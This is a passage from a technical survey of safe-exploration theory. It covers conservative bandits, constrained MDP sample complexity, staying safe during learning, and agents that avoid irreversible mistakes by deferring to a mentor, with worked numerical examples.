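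The proof uses the method of similar worlds described earlier. In the first world, every alternative is worse than the default by $\Delta$. In each of $K$ other worlds, one alternative is better than the default by $\Delta$. A learner needs about $\frac{1}{4\Delta^2}$ plays of an action to tell which case it is in. In the first world, each of those plays loses $\Delta$, so testing all $K$ actions loses about $\frac{K}{4\Delta}$.

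In the last row of the table, the learner may lose 5 in total. With $\Delta=0.2$, each test takes 6.25 plays, so testing four actions takes 25 plays and loses 5, the entire permitted loss. A learner that kept its regret below 155 in each of the other four worlds would have to use more than 25 plays for testing in the first world, which would break the constraint. A learner that tests less may miss an action that is better by 0.2, which would lose 2,000 over all 10,000 rounds.

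This argument uses the constraint only in the last round. The same worst-case lower bound therefore applies to a learner that may fall behind early and catch up later, so it does not measure how much performance a learner loses by staying safe in every round. Being allowed to fall behind early did help in the simulations, where an algorithm with a limit only on its final total could explore early and performed very well.

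The lower bound of Yang and colleagues also depends on how good the default is. Up to constants, they replace the safety term with

$$\frac{K\Delta_0}{\alpha\mu_0\,(\alpha\mu_0+\Delta_0)}.$$

The two bounds agree if $\Delta_0$ is at least nine times $\alpha\mu_0$, which at $\alpha\mu_0=0.05$ means a default at least 0.45 below the best action. If the default is only 0.005 below the best, the penalty is about a tenth as large, because the rounds spent saving then lose little. A gap that small seems more likely for a page that a company's engineers have refined for years.

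In practice, much of the penalty may come from imprecise estimates. In *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits*, Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) simulated a version of Conservative UCB that could check the true constraint, which no real learner can do. Its regret was almost the same as ordinary UCB's, while the real version, which relies on pessimistic estimates, had much higher regret. Their own algorithm uses the total reward received so far to estimate its past performance more tightly, and it falls back on the default only if no other promising action passes the safety check. It outperformed earlier methods in experiments on synthetic and real problems, although its worst-case bound is no better. They also proved that the penalty shrinks if a manager checks the constraint only periodically.

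### Why a fixed limit on losses is much more expensive

In every row of the table, the permitted loss multiplied by the safety term is about 777, the square of the ordinary term, so halving the permitted loss doubles the safety term. Lattimore (2015) had already proved a more general relation in *The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits*. The regret against an action is how much more reward the learner would have gained by always playing that action. If an algorithm's worst-case regret against one favoured action is $B$, its worst-case regret against some other action is at least of order $nK/B$. Lattimore also gave an algorithm that reaches every point on this frontier up to a constant factor.

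The relation explains why a percentage limit adds little regret in the long run. At $\alpha=0.1$, the permitted loss grows from 500 after 10,000 rounds to 50,000 after a million, while the safety term stays at 1.6. If the company instead insists on never losing more than 10 in total, in the same units, its regret against the best design is of order 4,000 after 10,000 rounds and 400,000 after a million, leaving out constants. That is 0.4 per round in both cases, so more time doesn't help. With a fixed limit on its losses, the learner cannot run enough tests to be sure of finding a better action.

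This impossibility does not apply if the learner also sees the rewards of the actions it did not take, because it can then learn about the alternatives while playing the default. In Lattimore's algorithm for this case, the learner gives each action a prior weight $\rho_i$, and its regret against action $i$ is of order $\sqrt{n\ln(1/\rho_i)}$. Giving the default a weight of $1-1/n$ makes the regret against it about 1. If the four alternatives share the remaining weight, the regret against each is about 326 over 10,000 rounds, compared with 127 under equal weights. So the learner can protect the default almost completely and still learn at nearly the usual rate. An investor who can follow the price of every share is in this position, but the company isn't, since it never learns what a visitor would have done on a different page.

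### Defaults that already explore

A learner that sees only its own rewards can still keep its loss relative to the default to a constant if the default is random. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who picks each move at random with equal probability breaks even on average against anyone, but never exploits a weak opponent. *Best of Both Worlds* (Müller, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that loses at most 1 more than such a default in expectation, even if an opponent chooses the costs. Against an opponent who keeps playing badly, its winnings grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The algorithm starts by playing almost entirely like the default, and doubles the weight on a standard learning algorithm whenever the default appears to be doing badly.

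The default must take every action with probability at least $\delta$. Regret against the best action is then at most of order $\sqrt n/\delta$, up to logarithms. Müller and colleagues proved that no algorithm with constant loss to the default can guarantee regret below order $\sqrt{n/\delta}$. With $\delta=0.01$, requiring constant loss to the default multiplies the usual $\sqrt n$ by between 10 and 100.

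In games, where a random default is often the natural one, this does avoid the impossibility result, but it helps the company less. Suppose that each of the four new designs is worse than the old page by 0.2. A default that shows each of them to 1% of visitors earns 80 less over 10,000 rounds than the old page alone. The algorithm loses almost nothing compared with that mixed default, but the company has already given up the 80 to exploration by adopting it.

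*Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, October 2026) extended this approach to choices made of several parts, such as a route made of road segments. The default now has to use every segment with probability at least $\delta$, but it need not use every route. The expected loss of their algorithm, DUET, relative to the default is at most logarithmic in the number of rounds, $n$. For a plain bandit with costs between 0 and 1 and $\delta=0.01$, the bound is 48 after 10,000 rounds and 62 after a million. DUET's regret against the best fixed choice is of order $\sqrt n$ up to logarithmic factors if an opponent sets the costs, and only a power of $\log n$ if the costs are independent draws and one choice is clearly best. DUET can be run without knowing in advance the number of rounds or which of these cases applies.

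DUET uses something like a safety budget. It gives the learning algorithm more weight only after that algorithm has built up enough estimated gain over the default to cover the larger risk in the next phase. Its guarantee is weaker than Conservative UCB's in one respect, because it limits the average loss at any fixed time rather than holding with high probability throughout a run.

Hu and colleagues also proved that they could not simply drop the condition on the default. If the default always takes the first of two actions, any algorithm whose loss relative to the default is logarithmic must have regret of order at least $n/\log n$ against the other action for some costs. This agrees with Lattimore's frontier.

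### Rewards set by an opponent

The percentage limit of Wu and colleagues may carry a larger penalty if an opponent chooses the rewards of the alternatives. A standard algorithm can then lose up to order $\sqrt{Kt}$ in $t$ rounds, and the permitted loss $\alpha\mu_0 t$ reaches that level only after about $K/(\alpha\mu_0)^2$ rounds. Their method may have to play the default for that long, so its penalty is of order $K/(\alpha\mu_0)^2$ up to logarithmic factors. At $\alpha\mu_0=0.05$, this is 20 times the penalty for ordinary random rewards.

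In 2016 they did not know whether the algorithm, the analysis or the problem was responsible for the difference, and the question still appears to be open. Lattimore narrows the possibilities with an algorithm for rewards set by an opponent that comes within a logarithmic factor of the same frontier. If the limit applies only to the expected total at the end of the run, the penalty is therefore of order $K/(\alpha\mu_0)$ for these rewards too, up to that factor. Any further penalty would have to come from keeping to the limit throughout the run or with high probability.

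### Contexts and longer tasks

In a linear contextual bandit, each action has $d$ known features that can change from round to round, for example with the visitor to a website, and its expected reward is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) gives an algorithm that plays the most promising action only if the constraint would hold under the least favourable plausible weights. Its safety penalty does not grow with time. An ordinary bandit is the special case in which each action has its own separate feature, so the penalty there need not grow with time either, as Conservative UCB's does slowly through $L$. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (Du, Wang and Huang, 2021) also obtains a penalty that does not grow with time, for a constraint on the reward the learner actually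 receives rather than its expected value.

In reinforcement learning, an action also affects which situation comes next. For tasks with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps per attempt, Yang and colleagues proved a lower bound of the same form with $H^3SA$ in place of $K$. With ten states, four actions and five steps, this factor is 5,000 instead of 4. The reward lost to learning without the safety guarantee also grows, but only with the square root of $H^3SA$, so the extra loss from the guarantee is relatively larger in longer tasks.

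A limit on the running total allows one terrible attempt if enough good ones came before it. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) instead applies the limit to each attempt separately. A limit on the running total also assumes that later reward can make up for any loss, which is not true of mistakes that cannot be undone. All of these constraints measure safety by the reward itself, but *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) proves that exploring from a safe default also causes an unavoidable additive loss in performance when a separate signal measures safety.

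## How much more data does zero constraint violation need than small violations?

If a separate signal measures safety, extra reward cannot make up for unsafe behaviour. The standard model for this case is the constrained Markov decision process. It has $S$ states and $A$ actions, and every step yields a reward and a safety score, each between 0 and 1. Anything earned $t$ steps ahead counts for only $\gamma^t$ of its value, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1, so neither total can exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$. The agent's problem is

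$$\max_\pi V_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_c(\pi)\ge b,$$

where $V_r$ and $V_c$ are the expected totals of reward and safety score under the policy $\pi$. For example, a network of wireless sensors should send as much data as possible while its average power use stays below a limit. Since the constraint applies to an expected total, a single run can still fall short of $b$.

The learning problem has two versions. In both, the goal is to find a policy whose reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the highest reward achievable under the constraint $V_c(\pi)\ge b$. Relaxed feasibility allows $V_c$ to fall short of $b$ by up to $\varepsilon$, and strict feasibility allows no shortfall. The difficulty of the strict version depends on the Slater constant $\zeta=\max_\pi V_c(\pi)-b$, the largest margin by which any policy can satisfy the constraint.

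Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, studied a learner that can query a simulator. Leaving out logarithms, relaxed feasibility needs about

$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}$$

samples, the same as a problem with no constraint at all. Strict feasibility needs about

$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^5\zeta^2\varepsilon^2},$$

and Vaswani and colleagues proved a matching lower bound. The surcharge for allowing no violation is therefore a factor of $1/((1-\gamma)^2\zeta^2)$. With ten states, four actions, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the relaxed version takes about 4 million samples, ignoring constants.

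| Slater constant $\zeta$ | Share of the largest possible total | Surcharge | Samples for strict feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 1 | 4 million |
| 1 | 10% | 100 | 400 million |
| 0.1 | 1% | 10,000 | 40 billion |

The first row shows no extra data because a margin of 10 is possible only with a threshold of zero, which every policy meets. The lower bound holds for $\gamma$ close enough to 1 and small $\varepsilon$, so the other rows show how the data requirement scales, not exact counts.

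Zero violation adds only a need for more data. With enough samples, the learner's policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best permitted policy in both versions. The constraint itself may also lower the best achievable reward, but these theorems do not measure that loss.

### Why the safety score needs a finer estimate

Vaswani and colleagues use a choice between two actions to explain why zero violation needs more data. With a discount factor of $\gamma=0.9$, one action earns a total reward of 10 but falls short of the constraint threshold by $\zeta$, and the other earns nothing but exceeds the threshold by $\zeta$. The best policy that meets the constraint chooses each action half the time and earns 5.

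Now suppose the learner underestimates the safe action's score by 0.01. To be sure of meeting the threshold, it then has to play that action with probability $\zeta/(2\zeta-0.01)$, which lowers the reward by only 0.025 if $\zeta=1$ but by 0.26 if $\zeta=0.1$. An overestimate would lead the learner to break the constraint, so it has to plan for the pessimistic value. Under relaxed feasibility with $\varepsilon=0.1$, an error of 0.01 in either direction would not matter.

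In general, an error of $\varepsilon'$ in the safety score reduces reward by an amount of order $\varepsilon'/((1-\gamma)\zeta)$. To lose at most $\varepsilon$ of reward, the learner must estimate the score to within about $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)\zeta$, which is 0.001 in the last row of the table. Errors shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the number of samples, so this takes about $1/((1-\gamma)^2\zeta^2)$ times as much data as estimating the score to within $\varepsilon$.

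The algorithm that achieves these bounds estimates the transition probabilities from an equal number of samples for every state and action. It then plans in the estimated model with a weight on the safety score, raising the weight when a policy's score is below the threshold and lowering it when the score is above. It returns a mixture of the policies it has found. For relaxed feasibility it plans with a threshold slightly below $b$, and for strict feasibility with one slightly above. The algorithm doesn't need to know $\zeta$ in advance, because it can estimate $\zeta$ from additional samples.

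The lower bound again uses nearly identical problems. Vaswani and colleagues construct $SA+1$ of them, which differ only in how likely one action is to leave the state unchanged. When the margin is small, the difference in reward is much smaller than $\varepsilon$, so a learner with no constraint could ignore it. But the same difference in safety score changes which policies the constraint permits, so a learner allowed no violations has to test every action in every state.

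"Zero violation" here means that the returned policy meets the constraint with probability $1-\delta$. Raising this probability requires relatively little extra data, because the lower bound grows only with $\ln(1/4\delta)$. Reducing the allowed failure probability from 1% to one in a million raises the bound by a factor of about 4.

### Long-run averages, several constraints and learning without a simulator

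Strict feasibility also needs more data than relaxed feasibility when rewards are not discounted. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (Wei, Li and Yang, 2025) studies agents that maximise their average reward per step over an unlimited future. Under a condition on the variance, learning takes about $SAM/\varepsilon^2$ samples for relaxed feasibility and $SAM/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$ for strict feasibility, where $M$ measures how long the starting state continues to matter. The margin $\zeta$ is now at most 1, so a margin of 10% again multiplies the data needed by 100. Lower bounds show that the factor $1/\zeta^2$ is necessary, although one part of $M$ is proved necessary only for algorithms that sample all states and actions evenly.

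*Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos, 2025) gives an algorithm for problems with $d$ constraints. Its bound on the data needed grows in proportion to $d$ when small violations are allowed and to $d^3$ when none are. With three constraints, the bounds are 3 and 27 times as large as with one. These are only upper bounds, and the cube is probably not necessary. The paper cites an earlier zero-violation algorithm whose bound grows only in proportion to $d$, though it has an extra factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

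Many agents have no simulator and have to learn by acting. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) shows that similar results hold for them. For tasks of $H$ steps, its algorithm needs about $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ attempts for relaxed feasibility and $SAH^5/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$ for strict feasibility. The strict figure matches the lower bound of Vaswani and colleagues, with $H$ in place of $1/(1-\gamma)$. Strict feasibility applies only to the policy the algorithm returns at the end, so its attempts while learning may violate the constraint.

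### Staying safe in every round

Violations during learning are harmless in a simulator, but a power company that adjusts prices to manage demand must not overload the grid while it learns how customers respond. *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2019) models this kind of problem. In each of $T$ rounds, the learner picks a vector $x$ and observes a loss of $\mu^\top x$ plus noise, where $\mu$ is unknown. With high probability, it must also keep $\mu^\top Bx$ at or below a limit $c$ in every round. It knows $B$ and $c$ but never observes $\mu^\top Bx$ directly.

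Amani and colleagues' algorithm, Safe-LUCB, starts from a bound on the length of $\mu$, which guarantees that a small set of actions around zero is safe for every $\mu$ within the bound. It first plays random actions from this set to estimate $\mu$, then plays the most promising action among those that are safe for every plausible value of $\mu$. The best safe action may not be among those actions, and they call the resulting loss the "regret of safety".

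How long this loss lasts depends on the safety gap $\Delta=c-\mu^\top Bx^*$, the room that the best safe action $x^*$ leaves below the limit. The Slater constant measures the room left by the safest policy, which may perform poorly. If the learner knows that $\Delta$ is positive, a first phase of order $1/\Delta^2$ rounds, up to logarithms, is enough to certify the best action. Total regret is then of order $\sqrt T$, as without a constraint. If $\Delta$ is zero or unknown, the bound rises to order $T^{2/3}$. Over a million rounds, that is 10,000 instead of 1,000, ignoring constants.

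The $T^{2/3}$ figure is an upper bound for one algorithm, and Amani and colleagues left open whether a better algorithm could improve it. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2025) later achieved $\sqrt T$ in a related model, even when the best policy lies exactly on the limit. In that model, the learner observes the safety costs of its actions and knows one strictly safe policy and its expected costs. It chooses at random between the safe policy and a more promising one, so that the expected cost stays within the limit in every attempt.

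For example, suppose costs lie between 0 and 1, the limit is 0.5 and the safe action costs 0.1. The learner can try a completely unknown action 44% of the time from the first round, because even if that action costs 1, the average cost is 0.5. If the safe action costs 0.45, the learner can experiment only 9% of the time, and it cannot experiment at all if the safe action costs 0.5. This guarantee is weaker than a limit on every action, since the unknown action may well cost more than 0.5.

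Stradi and colleagues also proved that if an algorithm's total violation grows more slowly than $\sqrt T$, its regret must be at least of order $\sqrt T/\zeta$ on some problems, even with a single state and one constraint. The two-action example suggests why. After $t$ rounds, the learner's estimate of the safety cost is off by about $1/\sqrt t$, and guarding against that error loses about $1/(\zeta\sqrt t)$ in reward. Over $T$ rounds, these losses add up to order $\sqrt T/\zeta$. For small margins, the upper bound for their algorithm contains $1/\zeta^2$ at best, so at $\zeta=0.1$ the true factor could be between about 10 and 100.

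### Why the learner needs a safe place to start

To avoid all violations, a learner needs some prior knowledge of a safe action. According to Stradi and colleagues, Bernasconi and colleagues proved in 2022 that without further assumptions, no learner can both stay safe throughout and keep its regret growing more slowly than $T$, even in a simple bandit. If every action might be unsafe, the learner has no first action it can safely take. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) therefore also assumes that the learner has a strictly safe policy.

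In many applications this is reasonable, because doing nothing is safe. For medicine, *Eluder-Dimension-Free Regret for Stage-Wise Constrained Contextual Bandits via Offline Regression* (2025) suggests a conservative treatment with known risk. Its limit applies in each context separately, so caution with one kind of patient cannot offset a dangerous choice for another. A learner that knows an action is safe, but not by how much, may need time to find out. The learner in *Safe Quantum Stochastic Linear Bandits* (2026) plays its safe action repeatedly until it can certify a large enough margin.

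A starting point can also be safe but uninformative. *Price of Safety in Linear Best Arm Identification* (Shang, Barlier and colleagues, 2023) studies a learner that must identify the best safe action without ever taking an unsafe one. The learner can scale actions down, as a doctor can lower a dose, and it knows a scale at which all of them are safe. At a tenth of the dose the effect is a tenth as large, so with the same noise the learner needs 100 times as many trials for the same precision. The paper's algorithm needs an initial phase of such trials, which adds a term to its data requirement. Shang and colleagues describe the lower bound for this problem as unclear, so the extra term is established only for their algorithm.

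If only the final choice has to be safe, a constraint can reduce the data required. *Active Learning with Safety Constraints* (Camilleri, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three actions. The first is safe and the best. The second is almost as good but very unsafe, and the third is only slightly unsafe but much worse. Without a constraint, a learner looking for the exact best action would need many samples to separate the first two. With the constraint, it can quickly rule out the second as unsafe and the third as poor. The paper's algorithm rules out each action by showing either that it is unsafe or that it is worse than another choice, whichever is easier. Its guarantee allows the final choice to exceed the safety limit by a small tolerance.

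### When the surcharge disappears

Vaswani and colleagues' extra data requirement disappears if the algorithm may violate the constraint by as much as the permitted error in reward. A smaller tolerance removes part of the requirement. Running the relaxed algorithm with a tolerance of $\tau$ instead of $\varepsilon$ multiplies the data needed by $(\varepsilon/\tau)^2$. In the last row of the table, a tolerance of 0.01 would therefore lower the data multiplier from 10,000 to 100.

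A developer who can't tolerate any violation may be able to give up reward instead of collecting more data. In the row with $\zeta=1$, the developer can raise the threshold by 0.1 and run the relaxed algorithm. Its shortfall is at most 0.1, so the resulting policy still meets the original constraint. A 9-to-1 mix of the best permitted policy and the safest one would meet the raised threshold and lose at most a tenth of the maximum reward. So 4 million samples are enough to find a policy with no violation and a reward within 1.1 of the best, while getting within 0.1 with no violation may take 400 million. This doesn't help when $\zeta=0.1$, because raising the threshold uses up the whole margin and could sacrifice all of the reward.

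If the best permitted policy already exceeds the original threshold by 0.1, raising the threshold by up to 0.1 doesn't reduce the best achievable performance, and zero violation takes no more data than small violations. The lower bound applies to problems where the best policy is at or very near the limit. Such problems may be common in practice, since a constraint hardly needs enforcing if the best policy satisfies it by a wide margin.

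Knowing the transition probabilities also removes the need for extra data, because finding the best permitted policy is then a linear program, which requires no samples. Developers who lack an exact model of the environment still need the extra data to learn about it. They can draw the samples from a simulator, which takes computation instead of real-world data, but the strict guarantee then holds only for the simulated world. If the simulated safety score is off by more than the policy's margin, the policy can violate the constraint in reality, however many samples the developer draws.

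Tolerance has a similar effect on safety during learning. Stradi and colleagues give another algorithm that needs no known safe policy and has regret of order $\sqrt T$ with no factor of $1/\zeta$. Its total violation may also grow like $\sqrt T$, but the average violation per round still shrinks towards zero. A third algorithm finds a safe policy and keeps the total violation below a constant, however long it runs. The lower bound also applies to that algorithm, so tolerating a fixed amount of violation can replace the known safe policy but cannot remove the factor of $1/\zeta$.

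## Can an agent explore enough to become optimal and still avoid irreversible mistakes?

Most learning algorithms with proven guarantees assume that an agent can recover from every mistake. In a bandit with rewards between 0 and 1, a bad choice loses at most 1, so the learner can try every option and still recover. In reinforcement learning, researchers usually assume either that the agent goes back to the start after each attempt or that the environment is ergodic, meaning the agent can get from any state to any other. Neither assumption fits a self-driving car, which can cause a fatal crash that no later action can undo.

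*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates the difficulty with the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing indicates which is which. If the rewards are 1 and 0 per step and the agent runs for 1,000 steps, any strategy has at least an even chance of choosing wrongly in one of the two possible worlds, and so loses at least about 500 on average in that world. Learning cannot help, because the agent must make the only choice that matters before it has any evidence.

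A more modest goal is asymptotic optimality, which Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter defined in 2011. The agent only has to eventually act as well as possible from whatever situation it has reached by then. An agent in Hell meets this standard, because all its actions are equally bad. Even so, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that, under one assumption about the real environment, an agent guaranteed to be asymptotically optimal in every computable environment will end up destroyed or incapacitated.

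### Why such an agent has to try everything

Let $V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t})$ be the value of policy $\pi$ in environment $\mu$ after the history $h_{<t}$. This is the expected future reward, discounted and scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Let $V^*_\mu(h_{<t})$ be the highest value that any policy could achieve from the same history. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, with probability 1,

$$V^*_\mu(h_{<t})-V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t})\;\to\;0$$

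in every environment whose probabilities a computer program can calculate. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over time goes to 0, so it may keep having bad stretches as long as they become rare.

*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) presents an agent called Inq that achieves the strong version of asymptotic optimality. Inq explores more often the more it expects to learn. It has to act partly at random because no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal.

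The theorem about destruction assumes "No Heaven", meaning that the real environment offers no way to secure near-maximal reward forever. Under this assumption, for any event, including its own destruction or harm to someone else, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will with probability 1 either make the event happen or lose access to it. The agent has access to an event if some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which a fixed course of action would cause the event with at least some fixed probability. The same result holds for weakly asymptotically optimal agents, except that the situation has to recur in a positive share of all steps.

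To see why, suppose an agent keeps passing a lever but pulls it only three times. Imagine a second world that is identical to the real one until the fourth pull, which brings maximal reward forever. This world is also computable, so the agent has to become optimal in it. The agent never pulls the lever a fourth time, so its experience is the same in both worlds. But in the second world, the best policy has a value of 1 whenever the agent passes the lever, while the agent's own value always stays at least some fixed margin below 1. This contradicts strong asymptotic optimality. The same argument works for any finite number of pulls and any course of action, so the agent must try everything infinitely often. If each pull carries a 1% risk of destruction, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving 100 pulls and a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000.

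The theorem doesn't say when destruction would happen, so an agent might operate usefully for a very long time first. Losing access to an event can also be harmless, for example if an operator permanently removes the lever. Cohen and colleagues use the word "incapacitated" because a capable agent in the real world, such as a person or an autopilot, could normally destroy itself if it tried. They accept that the word would not suit a chess program.

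### An agent that stops exploring

An agent can avoid this by deciding that further exploration is not worth the risk. AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable environment and maximises its expected reward, may do so. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) treats the resulting failure to become optimal as a defect that better exploration can fix. Cohen and colleagues' theorem implies that any fix that achieves asymptotic optimality in every computable environment also exposes the agent to every disaster it can reach.

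Cohen and colleagues give an example with two actions. The first always pays 0.5. The second either pays nothing until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or never pays at all. The agent initially gives each case a probability of one half. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action once at the start has a value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it will ever pay falls to about 1%. Another try is then worth at most 0.455, so the agent does better to stop trying the second action.

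If the second action does start giving reward at step 1,000, the agent will get half the reward it could have and never find out. So it is not asymptotically optimal, but it loses reward only in a world it had good reason to think unlikely.

### Small risks that multiply

In their earlier paper on asking for help, Plaut and colleagues studied an agent whose only aim is to avoid catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm. In each of $T$ rounds it sees an input $x_t$ and either takes an action $y_t$ or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$ is the probability of getting through that round without a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The chance of getting through all the rounds is the product of the payoffs. With $\pi^m$ for the mentor's policy, the regret is

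$$R_T=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,\pi^m(x_t))-\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t).$$

An agent that takes a 99.9% safe action in each of 1,000 rounds has only a 37% chance of survival. Total regret therefore has to go to zero as the number of rounds $T$ grows, whereas most learning theory requires this only of the average regret per round. The number of questions the agent asks its mentor should also grow more slowly than $T$, so that it relies on the mentor less over time.

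Without a mentor or any other clue, an agent cannot explore enough to become optimal and still avoid irreversible mistakes. Suppose it has to choose ten times between a safe action and a fatal one, with nothing to tell them apart. Its chance of surviving all ten choices is 1 in 1,024, while a mentor who knows the safe action always survives.

Real situations usually offer clues, because what was safe in one case tends to be safe in similar cases. Plaut and colleagues express this as local generalization:

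$$|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))|\;\le\;L\,\|x-x'\|.$$

If the agent copies what the mentor did for a similar input $x'$, its chance of avoiding catastrophe differs from the mentor's by at most $L$ times the distance between the inputs. If the agent has seen the mentor handle similar cases, this rules out the ten blind guesses, because the copied action cannot be fatal.

Yet the agent still needs constant supervision in the worst case. Plaut and colleagues proved that for every algorithm whose number of questions grows more slowly than $T$,

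$$\lim_{T\to\infty}\;\sup_{\mu,\,\pi^m}\;\mathbb E[R_T]=1.$$

Regret cannot exceed 1, so for large $T$ there are worlds in which the mentor is almost certain to avoid catastrophe and the agent is almost certain to cause one. This holds even if the inputs are independent random numbers between 0 and 1 and the agent knows $L$ and all the inputs in advance.

In a numerical version of their construction, $L=1$ and the agent has a million rounds and may ask 1,000 questions. The range from 0 to 1 is divided into about 31,600 sections. In each section, one action is perfectly safe, and the other has a risk that rises from zero at the edges to 0.0016% in the middle. A coin toss for each section determines which action is safe. The agent never asks about roughly 97% of the sections, and in those it chooses wrongly half the time on average. It makes about 484,000 wrong choices, each adding an average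 risk of 0.0008%, so it has a 2% chance of survival. With 100 million rounds, 10,000 questions and a million sections, the chance falls to about 4 in a million.

The number of sections can be neither too small nor too large. If there were only 1,000, the agent could ask once in each and make no mistakes. If there were a million for a million rounds, local generalization would keep the risks so small that even an agent that always chose wrongly would have at least a 61% chance of survival. The proof works because, when the number of questions grows more slowly than $T$, the number of sections can be set between the number of questions and $T$.

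### When the mentor can step back

The construction needs a mentor whose behaviour becomes more complicated as $T$ grows. If the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn, the agent can do much better. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs for which the class contains every possible combination of answers. Plaut and colleagues gave an algorithm whose regret and rate of asking the mentor both go to zero if the VC dimension is finite and the inputs are somewhat random. It also works when an opponent chooses the inputs, provided the class has a finite Littlestone dimension, which limits how many mistakes the opponent can force.

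To keep mistakes rare, the algorithm uses a standard learning method to predict what the mentor would do, and occasionally asks the mentor at random to improve its predictions. It also asks whenever the current input is too far from every earlier input for which the mentor recommended the predicted action, which limits the danger of each mistake.

For inputs described by a single number, Plaut and colleagues give a second algorithm with explicit constants. Suppose the inputs lie between 0 and 1, $L=1$, and the mentor switches from one action to another at some unknown threshold. Over a million rounds, the algorithm can keep the probability of catastrophe within 0.4 percentage points of the mentor's while asking at most about 158,000 questions. Over 100 million rounds, the limit on the gap shrinks to 0.04 points, and the limit on the share of rounds with a question falls from 16% to 5%. These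 guarantees hold even if an opponent chooses all the inputs. In ordinary online learning, an opponent could force unlimited mistakes by choosing inputs ever closer to the threshold, but here mistakes very close to the threshold are nearly harmless.

Local generalization and a learnable mentor are both necessary in this model. The construction with 31,600 sections satisfies local generalization, but its mentor is not learnable. Plaut and colleagues also proved that a learnable mentor is not enough without local generalization. If every departure from the mentor's action is fatal, the agent cannot avoid catastrophe with few questions, even if the mentor's class has a finite VC dimension and the inputs are somewhat random.

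An agent that avoids catastrophe might still accomplish nothing, so the 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues adds ordinary rewards. Its agent moves through an unlimited number of states, some of which it can never leave, and it never restarts. Regret is the mentor's total reward minus the agent's from the same starting point, so an agent that enters Hell when the mentor would have gone to Heaven loses nearly $T$. Plaut and colleagues proved that if an algorithm's total additional risk is at most $R$ in every world of the catastrophe model, its regret in rewards is at most $(T+1)R$. Roughly, this is because a mistake can lose at most 1 in each remaining step. Since $R$ goes to zero, the average loss per step does too.

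How quickly the agent can stop relying on the mentor depends heavily on $n$, the number of features that describe a situation. The 2024 algorithm queries the mentor in a fraction of rounds that shrinks like $T^{-1/(4n+2)}$. For the 2025 algorithm, the fraction shrinks like $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$. The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Features $n$ | Rounds until the 2024 algorithm asks 10% of the time | Rounds until the 2025 algorithm asks 10% of the time |
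|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10^{6}$ | $10^{4}$ |
| 3 | $10^{14}$ | $10^{8}$ |
| 10 | $10^{42}$ | $10^{22}$ |

With ten features, neither guarantee gives its agent any practical independence. But these are upper bounds on the number of questions, so better algorithms might need far fewer. Both agents also start with no knowledge and learn only by asking, and Plaut and colleagues expect that an initial set of recorded examples would help considerably.

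### Letting a mentor do the exploring

Cohen and colleagues responded to their theorem with Mentee, an agent that leaves all exploration to a mentor. Mentee starts with a probability for each possible environment and each possible mentor policy, and updates these as it learns. It needs no measure of similarity between situations. The more information it expects to gain from watching the mentor, the more likely it is to hand over control. There is only a finite amount to learn, so the probability of a handover goes to zero. In the long run, Mentee does at least as well as the mentor would from the same position.

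Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee on a grid of 100 cells, a fifth of which were traps that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than the mentor, Inq and two other asymptotically optimal agents. Inq and the other two explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor in about 7% of steps.

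Mentee's guarantee covers only exploration, so Mentee could still destroy itself while doing what it wrongly believes is best. The guarantee also compares Mentee with a mentor starting from Mentee's current situation, so a Mentee stuck in a trap counts as doing as well as a mentor stuck in the same trap.

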